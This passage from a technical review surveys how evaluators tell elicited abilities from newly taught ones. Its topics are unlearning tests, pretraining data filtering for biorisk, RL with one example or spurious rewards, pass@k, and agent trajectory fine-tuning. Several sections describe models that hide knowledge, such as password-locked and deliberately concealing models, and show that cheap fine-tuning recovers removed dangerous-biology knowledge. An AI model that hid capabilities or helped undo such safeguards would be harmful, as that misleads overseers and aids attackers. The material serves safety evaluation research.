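EDL is also noisy. If the losses on individual questions vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, the sum over 100 training questions has an uncertainty of about 5 bits. The test loss adds more uncertainty because the formula multiplies its error by n. One run could easily distinguish 90 bits from 1.8, but not 1.8 from zero. Donoway and colleagues suggest reporting how much EDL varies between datasets or between random orderings of the same dataset.

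The theory so far covers only SFT. Researchers who ask the same question about RL mostly argue over pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

### A scale with no natural dividing line

The difference between eliciting and teaching may be one of degree. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance on a task when the program can use a particular model. In tests on mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions, programs of a few kilobytes could adapt pretrained models to perform well. But in copies saved at different stages of training, pretraining often made strong performance possible only with programs of megabytes to gigabytes, and later training cut the length needed to under a kilobyte.

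A gigabyte can hold the text of about a thousand long books. Calling an ability latent when it takes a program that large to reach it would stretch the word's meaning a long way, but any cut-off between a kilobyte and a gigabyte would be arbitrary. A single training run can also bring out a model's existing ability in chemistry while correcting a few of its factual errors.

The number of bits may be more useful than the label to an evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could do, because it gives some idea of how much data the attacker would need. But it doesn't measure how hard that data is to get. A few hundred bits of a correct laboratory procedure might be available only from a handful of experts.

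Classification is hardest when a model combines old skills into a new one. Suppose a model can multiply single digits and add, but fails at long multiplication until someone fine-tunes it on a few examples. Donoway and colleagues count this as elicitation if the model already knows the components and training improves its use of them. Li and Liu's test could give the opposite answer, because it depends on whether the original model could have produced the behaviour within a finite number of attempts. If a calculation takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole calculation less than once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate to 97% per step, its success rate on the whole calculation rises to 54%. That training may need very few bits of information if one correction fixes every step.

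Whether to count long multiplication as an ability the model already has depends on the purpose of the test. An attacker with a few examples could get it out of the model with little effort, so a test of the most people could do with the model should count it. But a model that succeeds only once in a million attempts is very unlikely to do the calculation in deployment without further training. Arbitrary facts avoid much of this difficulty, because a model cannot work out one person's date of birth from another's. Some researchers therefore retrain a model on some of the facts deleted from it and test whether the held-out facts also come back.

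## Deleted knowledge and what retraining recovers

Machine unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, such as facts that could help someone build a weapon. Afterwards the model does badly on questions about that material, but it would also do badly if it still held the facts and no longer output them. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test to distinguish between these two cases in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

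They define removal strictly. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the weights of the trained model and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the fact if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different.

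Deeb and Roger use retraining to estimate how much knowledge remains in a model after unlearning. They unlearn a set of facts and split it at random into T and V. They then fine-tune the unlearned model on the facts in T and test it on the facts in V. If unlearning only trained the model not to state facts of this kind, training on T should weaken that tendency, and the model should answer questions about V correctly again too.

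The argument depends on the facts in T being independent of those in V. Suppose T contains the year a war began and V contains the year of its first battle. A model retrained on T that gives the correct year for the battle may have inferred it from the year the war began. But if nothing in T helps with V, accuracy on V well above guessing must come from knowledge that was still in the weights before retraining.

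Earlier tests measured how quickly a model relearned the deleted facts themselves. Evaluators had no baseline for how quickly a model that never knew the facts would learn them, and they had to keep training short to avoid teaching the answers. Training on facts that are independent of the tested ones doesn't teach the answers, so evaluators can train for much longer.

### Most unlearned facts come back

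Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four datasets. They split each into five parts of 157 questions, retrained the model on four parts (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with a different test part.

| Dataset | Facts | Where the model learned them | Recovery after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of 20th-century events | Pretraining | Over 88% |
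| MMLU | Exam questions, split by subject | Pretraining | Over 88% |
| WMDP-Deduped | Questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity | Pretraining | Over 88% |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people and birth years | Fine-tuning | High with RMU, under 35% with GD and RIA |

To make the WMDP questions independent, they cut 3,260 down to 785, removing near-duplicates and questions that test a skill.

They compared three unlearning methods:

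- **Gradient difference (GD)** makes the text of the unwanted facts less likely while preserving other text. Its loss is −L_forget + α · L_retain, where α sets how much weight the other text gets.
- **RMU** disturbs the model's internal activations on the unwanted material and leaves them alone elsewhere.
- **Random incorrect answer (RIA)** trains the model on false versions of each fact, such as wrong dates.

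In the main comparison, unlearning could lower accuracy on other knowledge by at most 5%. The recovery rate in the table is

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining).

This ratio slightly overstates recovery because it counts correct guesses. If the original model got 70% of four-choice questions right, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the retrained model got about 62% right. Counting only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, it would have recovered 81%, which is still most of what the methods were supposed to delete. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent this either. On Years, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on other knowledge fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the dates.

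By contrast, retraining recovered few of the birthdays after GD or RIA. Because the people are invented, Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model their birth years. To check that T and V were independent, they also took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, not far above guessing, so a recovery rate below 35% is close to what a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would produce. They suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are easy to remove, as ordinary password locks were, and warn that testing unlearning methods on freshly taught facts makes the methods look better than they are.

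In an early version of the experiment, by contrast, retraining recovered the deleted information. The dataset accidentally contained a few names twice, with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the team replaced them, and most of the recovery after GD and RIA disappeared. Deeb and Roger don't explain why a few duplicates mattered so much, but their experience shows that a small flaw in the data can greatly change the test's result.

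They also tried the test on a model they knew was hiding facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the knowledge in the first half stayed intact. They trained the model to go on giving other people's birthdays, so it had to hide particular facts instead of the whole topic. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

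The evidence that T and V are independent is weaker for the other three datasets. Llama 3 had already learned many of those facts, so Deeb and Roger couldn't use a model that hadn't learned them to check that training on T taught nothing about V. To get such a model, researchers have to keep the material out of pretraining.

### Models that never saw the material

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on all the data and others on data filtered to remove documents linked to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed any document containing two or more blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The team tested the models on WMDP questions about harmless biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the original multiple-choice test,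 so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a cloze version. The filtered models scored at chance on the cloze version and showed no visible loss of general knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on scientific text about the removed subjects. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. A few hundred steps or fewer can usually undo those methods.

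Another comparison is closer to Deeb and Roger's design. The team fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which taught them nothing about the removed biology. Models trained on the biology and then put through circuit-breaking, the technique used in some password-locked models, soon began to answer the biology questions again, while the filtered models did not improve. The circuit-broken models must therefore have kept the answers in their weights.

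Filtering removed the facts, but the models could still use them and performed well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An evaluator who tests such a model without documents or a search tool could therefore underestimate what it can do with them.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps, or 300 million tokens, is not much in absolute terms. It is less than 0.1% of the 550 billion tokens used in pretraining, and anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing would cost less than $100. Suitable text may be a bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering also doesn't always leave a gap in a model's knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks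 of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, although OpenAI had reduced the biology in its training data.

### When the held-out material is related

Developers of biological sequence models, which learn from DNA or proteins instead of text, also filter their data. The training data for Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi). In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the excluded viruses and tested it on others. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better.

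When they held out one species and trained on others from the same genus, perplexity on the held-out species fell within 50 steps to the level of harmless sequences from Evo 2's original training data. When they held out a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family, progress was much slower. In one family, perplexity fell by about 20% after 1,000 steps and stayed above the level of the harmless sequences. In another, it had not fallen significantly after 2,000 steps.

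The quick improvement within a genus isn't good evidence that retraining recovered hidden knowledge. Species in one genus are closely related and have similar genomes, so training on some of them teaches the model a lot about the others. The held-out genera are a fairer test because they are less closely related to the training data, and the model improved far less on them. Whether the knowledge was recovered or newly learned matters little to an attacker, because the within-genus result means they wouldn't need data on every species.

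Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned one copy of Evo 2 on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans and, as a control, another copy on genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. The first copy's median perplexity fell from 3.84 to 2.16 on the human viruses used in training, but only from 3.83 to 3.55 on 12 held-out viruses. The control copy reached 3.73 on the held-out viruses, and the difference between the copies was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement was therefore specific to the training sequences. The first copy also did slightly better than chance on a prediction task about a virus neither copy had seen, but much worse than a specialised tool.

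Neither study could compare the fine-tuned Evo 2 with a version trained without the filter, because no such version exists. Maiwald and colleagues trained both filtered and unfiltered models, using the ESM-2 protein model design at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They counted a filtered model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. After fine-tuning on the removed viral proteins, models of every size recovered on the two main measures, predicting hidden parts of a protein and predicting the effects of mutations. Fine-tuning cost less than a dollar for the smallest models and between $47 and $79 for the largest. These figures exclude the work of finding the data, though protein data is mostly public.

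This recovery happened mainly because retraining taught the model the missing knowledge. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from pretraining, the model got worse mostly on those families, so it could not infer them from the remaining ones. They did only one training run per filter at each model size, so small differences between sizes may be due to chance.

### What fast and slow relearning show

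*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why suppressed abilities return so quickly. The researchers worked with small models whose abilities they knew exactly, because they had either written those abilities into the weights with a program or trained the models on an artificial grammar. One model could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string. The researchers fine-tuned it to count a different letter, using strings in which the difference between the two counts was always the same. If the second letter always appears three more times than the first, for example, the model can keep its old counter and add three.

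Jain and colleagues call such an addition a *wrapper*. In their models, the old ability usually survived underneath. Removing a few weights or neurons could restore it, as could a few steps of fine-tuning on part of the original training data. They found similar behaviour in language models trained on TinyStories. By their definition, a model has a capability if a simple linear readout from one of its layers gives the right answer, even when the model's output is wrong. This definition includes abilities that no prompt would reveal. But they had built shortcuts into many of the tasks, which made a wrapper an easy solution. Fine-tuning may therefore change a large model more deeply when no existing ability is so easy to adapt.

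If the knowledge is still there, a model should relearn it quickly, but it can learn some new facts quickly too. The model in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* also learned identifier codes for 800 terms for human symptoms and traits. The study counted a term as latent knowledge if its code had turned up in random sampling before training. The model took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn these terms, compared with 11.4 for the others. After 20 epochs it knew 98% of the latent terms and 70% of the rest.

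On average, the model learned latent terms much faster than the others, but speed doesn't reliably show whether any single term was latent. The results imply that only about 60 of the 800 terms were latent. The model learned the others fastest around the fourth epoch, at nearly 10% of them per epoch, which is over 70 terms and more than all the latent ones together. An evaluator who assumed that every quickly learned term was old knowledge would therefore be wrong most of the time.

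A score can also rise because the model has got better at taking the test. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, and the models' scores on the biology questions often went up. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. Maiwald and colleagues saw a related effect when they fine-tuned their largest filtered model to predict the effects of mutations, using only non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of the model's initial gap with the unfiltered model on viral proteins. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead. Relearning speed, like EDL, is therefore most informative when compared with that of a model that was never trained on the material and goes through the same fine-tuning.

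Slow relearning suggests that the knowledge is missing, but it can have other causes. For example, some safeguards are designed to make fine-tuning harder. Deeb and Roger tested one of these, RepNoise, and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model, but only after trying many learning rates and training lengths. Their method could also miss facts that a model hides separately in different places, because retraining on the facts in T would not then recover those in V.

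The design is also hard to apply to abilities that can't be broken into separate facts. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example. Two programming tasks require much of the same knowledge, so training a model on one teaches it part of the other. Success on the other task then doesn't show that the model had the ability before the training.

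## Reinforcement learning on mathematics with almost no data

Mathematical skill, like coding, is hard to divide into independent facts, so Deeb and Roger's test doesn't suit it well. Researchers have instead cut the training data until it could hardly teach a model any maths. Most use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### One problem and a million attempts

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, cut the data to a single problem. After RL on it, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model built for maths, rose from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score. The averages over six maths tests are:

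| Model | Before RL | RL on one problem | RL on 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.7% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% |

One problem did nearly as well as 1,209 for all three models, but the Llama model gained little from either.

One of the best training problems was easy. In it, the pressure of wind on a sail varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed, and the model has to find the speed that produces a given pressure. The untrained model usually reached the last step, which is to take the cube root of 2,048, about 12.70. The answer key has 12.8, which is slightly wrong. Before training, 57.8% of the model's attempts ended in 12.7 or 12.70, and 6.3% ended in 12.8. Correcting the key made little difference to the result.

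To find such problems, the team first ran RL on the full set and ranked the problems by how much the model's accuracy on each varied during training. The choice of problem did not matter very much. The team tried training on each of 14 problems alone, and 12 of them raised the MATH-500 score by 28 to 38 points. The other two had a wrong answer in the key or were too hard, so the model almost never earned a reward, but training on them still added 18 and 9 points.

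A single problem can supply many training signals because RL trains on the model's own attempts, which differ each time. Every step used 128 copies of the problem and eight attempts at each copy, 1,024 in all. GRPO compares the attempts within each group of eight. An attempt with reward r gets the weight

A = (r − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group),

and training makes attempts with a positive weight more likely and those with a negative weight less likely. If one attempt in eight is right, its weight is about +2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4. If only 12.8 counts as right and the model gives it 6.3% of the time, about 41% of groups contain the mix of successes and failures that GRPO needs, so the first step provides about 52 useful comparisons.

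Before step 100, the model was already solving its training problem almost every time, but its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps. After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts, its answers to the training problem mixed correct working with gibberish in several languages, while its answers to test problems stayed readable. RL on one problem therefore needs a lot of computing even though it needs almost no data.

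Much of the gain did not depend on rewarding right answers. Wang and colleagues' training loss included an entropy term, which encourages the model to spread its probability over more possible tokens and so vary its attempts. When they trained with this term alone, without the reward, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B still reached 63.4% on MATH-500 within 20 steps, a gain of 27 points compared with 38 from RL on one problem. Before training, the model had responded to one test problem by repeating the word "Highlight" without ever reaching an answer. The team says that fixing the format of the answers may account for much of the improvement from both the full dataset and single problems, although the sail problem added something beyond that.

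*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that RL on one well-chosen maths problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects worked even better.

Two other 2025 projects, LIMO and s1, used SFT on several hundred and 1,000 worked solutions, respectively. Worked solutions show the method as well as the answer, so a gain from hundreds of them is weaker evidence that the model already knew how to solve the problems.

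### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) went further and gave rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether an answer was correct. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The original model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 points |
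| A particular wrong answer that the original model often gave | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 points |

Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from the coin toss or the wrong answers, and some got worse.

Before training, the Qwen model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It got 60.9% of problems right when it wrote code and 28.0% when it reasoned only in words. Training with any of the false rewards raised the share of responses containing code to about 90% or more.

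A prompt could produce much of the same effect. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points without any training. The same opening cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so using code only helps a model that has learned to do it well. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, used code in 92% of its responses but did better without it, and RL with correct rewards improved its score mainly by making it use code less often.

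Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards on a model's habits to clipping, a rule that limits how much each round of updates can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit, but the updates stop pushing it down at 0.72. Over many random updates, likely tokens tend to become likelier, which strengthens whatever the model already does most. Without clipping, the updates might be expected to cancel out, because GRPO's weights average zero under random rewards. In runs without it, the steady improvement disappeared, and separate runs got better or worse by chance.

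Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model could complete any of the problems from a May 2025 benchmark, which is newer than both models.

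Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards brought steady gains, random rewards made training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. The researchers conclude that false rewards work because of contamination, not mathematical strength. The evidence for contamination is strong, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't rule out that a useful habit also contributes. Long calculations with random numbers leave little choice of method, so a habit that helps on MATH-500 might not help there.

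Scores on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ends, are also inconclusive. Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The model may have had no memorised answers to recall, or the problems may have been too hard for the habit to help much.

More recent work has not resolved the question. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) proposes an explanation for how false rewards can help even on uncontaminated tests. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites evidence that the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and calls the question open. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave a version of OLMo 2 random rewards and replaced the maths questions with random tokens. The results depended sharply on whether the prompt still included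 instructions to solve a maths problem. The researchers propose that the instructions elicit useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

These gains also depend on the starting score, which a different prompt can change. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher without the official chat template, and that most of its apparent improvement from RL only brought it up to that level. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's team, describes a prompt of irrelevant text that raised the same model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as the coin toss did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who reviewed the claims of several RL papers, argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model given a few-shot prompt before anyone credits RL with better reasoning.

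### What happens with more attempts

If RL only makes a model do more often what it could already do, the original model should catch up when it gets enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 2% success rate has a pass@100 of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Since nobody knows p exactly, evaluators draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and estimate

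pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They then average the result over all the problems in a test.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on maths, coding and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem.

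A model can get better on average and still solve fewer problems. Suppose a base model has a 2% success rate on each problem in a test, and RL raises the rate to 60% on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. The model's pass@1 rises from 2% to 30%, but its pass@100 falls from 87% to 50%. In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

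With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach some right answers by luck. The team therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six AIME 2024 problems they could judge, and to 24 of 25 GSM8K problems. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass every test.

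Yue and colleagues conclude that RL made the models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce, but did not extend what they could solve. As evidence, they report that the base model gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

By contrast, a model trained by SFT on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, scored well above its base model at every k. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also kept their lead after Wang and Heckel's test-time training, so two different methods suggest that these models had learned something new. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current RL methods, and suggest that larger runs, better exploration or practice over many steps might give different results.

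### Problems the base model never solves

A fall in the total can hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during RL, including problems from a benchmark not used in training, while other problems stopped being solvable. When the researchers restricted updates to problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

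This is good evidence against the strongest reading of Yue and colleagues' result, but 256 failures do not prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing all 256. Without any training, it would still have a 23% chance of solving the problem at least once in a second set of 256 attempts. A fair test has to give the base model a second set of attempts too, and count only the trained model's gains beyond the base model's.

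Tasks that combine many steps, such as long multiplication, are a clearer case. If a model completes the whole calculation once in a million attempts, its pass@256 is about 0.03%, but RL that makes each step more reliable can turn this into regular success. Wu and colleagues report that correct rewards took the model beyond the base model's ceiling on their generated arithmetic. Other replies to Yue and colleagues, including ProRL and work on composing skills, also point to tasks that base models fail at any practical k. Whether RL has added an ability in these cases or only combined old ones again depends on how "ability" is defined.

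Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where in a solution the benefit of RL arises. On 120 AIME problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10.0% and a version of it trained with RL scored 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but inserted the trained model's choice whenever the two models preferred different next tokens. These insertions, at about 4% of positions, raised the base model's score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL.

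Part of the benefit came from the first word. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and making the base model do the same raised its score to 13.2%. The later choices contributed more, and simple substitutes did not reproduce their effect. Using the base model's preferred token at the same positions gave only 14.7%. Sampling more heavily from the answers that the base model already favoured gave no consistent gain on AIME, although it should work if RL only sharpens existing preferences.

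These results do not fully support either side of the dispute. The base model can write 96% of a good solution, so RL cannot have taught it most of the maths. But the solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the other 4% is roughly 250 tokens that the base model would not have preferred. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) is closer to Yue and colleagues' view, concluding that RL changes which outputs a model produces but not how the model represents arithmetic errors internally.

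### When an RL run becomes further development

A small training set is not enough to show that RL only brought out an ability the model already had. In Go, RL has produced superhuman play through practice, starting from little more than the rules. A million attempts at one maths problem could in principle also build a skill. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, however, much of the gain appeared within 20 steps and without any reward, which is evidence against that explanation.

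A short RL run measures what the original model can do if that model already solves the test problems occasionally and training makes it solve them reliably. An evaluator can check this by sampling the original model a few hundred times on each problem. If the trained model succeeds mainly on problems that the original still fails in a fresh set of attempts, the run has developed the model further, and the score is useful only for estimating what attackers could achieve.

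A second run with random rewards is a useful control. *Probe with Participation Trophies* proposes training with random rewards to find out how well a model can perform without being told which answers are right. If the control run scores as high as the real one, the correct answers contributed nothing, and the gain came from format, habit or memorised test problems. Testing on problems written after the model's release would rule out memorisation.

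How much a rise in reliability matters depends on the task. An attacker who can check answers easily, such as by running a program, may do almost as well with 100 attempts from the original model as with one from the trained model. An increase from 2% to 60% matters much more if each attempt takes a lot of time or money, or if a failure would give the attacker away.

RL can also make a model worse for someone who has many attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the base model with the inserted tokens solved 67.5% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems the base model solved but the trained model did not, along with the final score. An evaluator who wants an upper limit on what people could get out of a model should therefore also test the base model with many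 attempts, and count a problem as solvable if either version solves it.

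## Training on agent trajectories

The tests described so far ask a model for a single response, whereas an agent works in a loop. At each turn, the model writes a command or tool call, and a surrounding program called a scaffold runs it and adds the result to the model's input. A coding agent may read files, run tests and edit code for dozens of turns. The full record of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results is called a trajectory.

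An agent can fail a task even if it could do every step. It may write a tool call that the scaffold can't read, repeat one command until time runs out, or stop before it has changed anything. Small error rates also compound over many turns. If a single unreadable tool call ends the run, cutting the error rate from 3% to 0.5% per turn raises the chance of completing 30 turns from 40% to 86%, without adding to the agent's knowledge of the task.

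In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight programming model, on repairing bugs in real software. The 7-billion-parameter version fixed 1.8% of the bugs. It took the same action three times in a row in 39.6% of its runs and left the code unchanged in 45.8%.

Researchers first trained models on trajectories to make them better agents, not to test them. *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 500 trajectories in which GPT-4 answered questions using a search engine. Llama2-7B's score on HotpotQA rose by 77% in relative terms. *AgentTuning* (2023) aimed to improve models on kinds of agent task they had not been trained on, without harming their general abilities.

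A good prompt can beat this training when there are few training trajectories. *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (2024) repeated the FireAct method with 162 trajectories on HotpotQA, and the trained agent scored over four points lower than an untrained one with six worked examples in its prompt. With 512 trajectories, the results were mixed. On StrategyQA, another question-answering test, the trained agent scored higher than the prompted one after training on just 283 trajectories.

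### From tasks to a trained agent

The work starts with tasks that a program can check. Pan and colleagues collected 2,438 reported bugs from 11 Python projects, each with the software installed and tests that a correct fix has to pass. Setting up these tasks took about 200 hours of manual work. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, started from working code and broke it, for example by having a language model rewrite a function or having a program delete a condition. They kept a change only if it made at least one passing test fail. This gave them about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of labour.

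Next, a stronger model, called the teacher, usually attempts the tasks, but the model under test can do this instead. Most attempts may fail. GPT-4o solved fewer than 10% of Pan and colleagues' tasks in every round, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 36% of 17,906 attempts at Yang and colleagues' tasks.

The researchers then discard the failed trajectories, a step called rejection sampling. Yang and colleagues found that training on successful trajectories produced a better agent than training on a random selection of the same size. They also kept at most three successes per task, because too many trajectories from easy tasks can lower performance. Filtering is based only on the final result, so a successful trajectory may include mistakes that the model learns to imitate.

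Training on the successes is ordinary SFT, except that the loss usually covers only the agent's own words. If the trajectory is a sequence of tokens y₁, y₂, …, the loss is

−Σ m_t · log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

where m_t is 1 for a token that the agent wrote and 0 for the task description and the tool results. The scaffold supplies the tool results, so the agent never needs to write them. Without this mask, much of the training would go into predicting file listings and error messages, and the model might learn to invent a command's output instead of waiting for it. The masked text stays in the model's input, so the model still learns which action to take after a given result.

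Trainers can instead split a trajectory into separate examples, each with the conversation so far as the prompt and the agent's next turn as the answer. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) split 33 trajectories into 181 examples this way and found that it worked better in their experiments.

The demonstrations have to match the format of the trained model's scaffold. Yang and colleagues' teacher model called tools through a built-in function, while their student model had to write its commands between tags. Training on the teacher's trajectories failed until the team converted them to the student's format. An evaluator who skipped this step could mistake a formatting problem for a missing ability.

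Both software teams tested their models on SWE-bench, the standard test of software repair, and excluded from the training data the 12 projects its problems come from.

### Software repair

The main results use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems checked by people. OpenAI, which stopped using it in February 2026, found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct fixes, though the share among all 500 is probably lower. Both flaws make the scores a poor guide to how well an agent repairs software. Comparing the same model before and after training is safer, since the faulty tests are the same both times. But if a model has seen a fix before, training may also help it recall the fix, as may have happened with Qwen models on MATH-500.

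| Base model | Source of trajectories | Number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Pan and colleagues | 491 | 1.8% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Pan and colleagues | 491 | 4.0% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Pan and colleagues | 491 | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Yang and colleagues | 5,016 | 6.8% | 40.2% |

Yang and colleagues also trained the 32-billion-parameter model on only 500 trajectories. This raised its score to 28.2%, about two-thirds of the full gain with a tenth of the data. The quality of the teacher model probably mattered too. Most of those 500 trajectories came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas most of Pan and colleagues' came from GPT-4o, which solved far fewer tasks. The full set came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was stronger still.

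An experiment in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) supports this reading. With trajectories collected in the same way for both sets of tasks, Yang and colleagues' much larger set produced a slightly worse agent than Pan and colleagues' set of real bugs. The number and variety of tasks therefore can't explain the whole difference between 20.6% and 40.2%.

Pan and colleagues saw no sign that improvement was levelling off at 491 trajectories. *SWE-Dev* (2025) also found that more trajectories kept helping, especially in larger models. By contrast, 512 demonstrations were barely better than four for the password-locked models. Either the agents were learning new things from the later trajectories, or an ability that a model has never practised as a whole takes far more examples to bring out.

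Testing a single attempt per bug also understates what the trained agent can do. Pan and colleagues' best agent fixed 42.8% of the bugs at least once in 16 attempts. Someone without the official tests would have to choose among those attempts, so the team trained a second model to pick the most promising one. The attempts it picked fixed 32.0% of the bugs.

### Security puzzles

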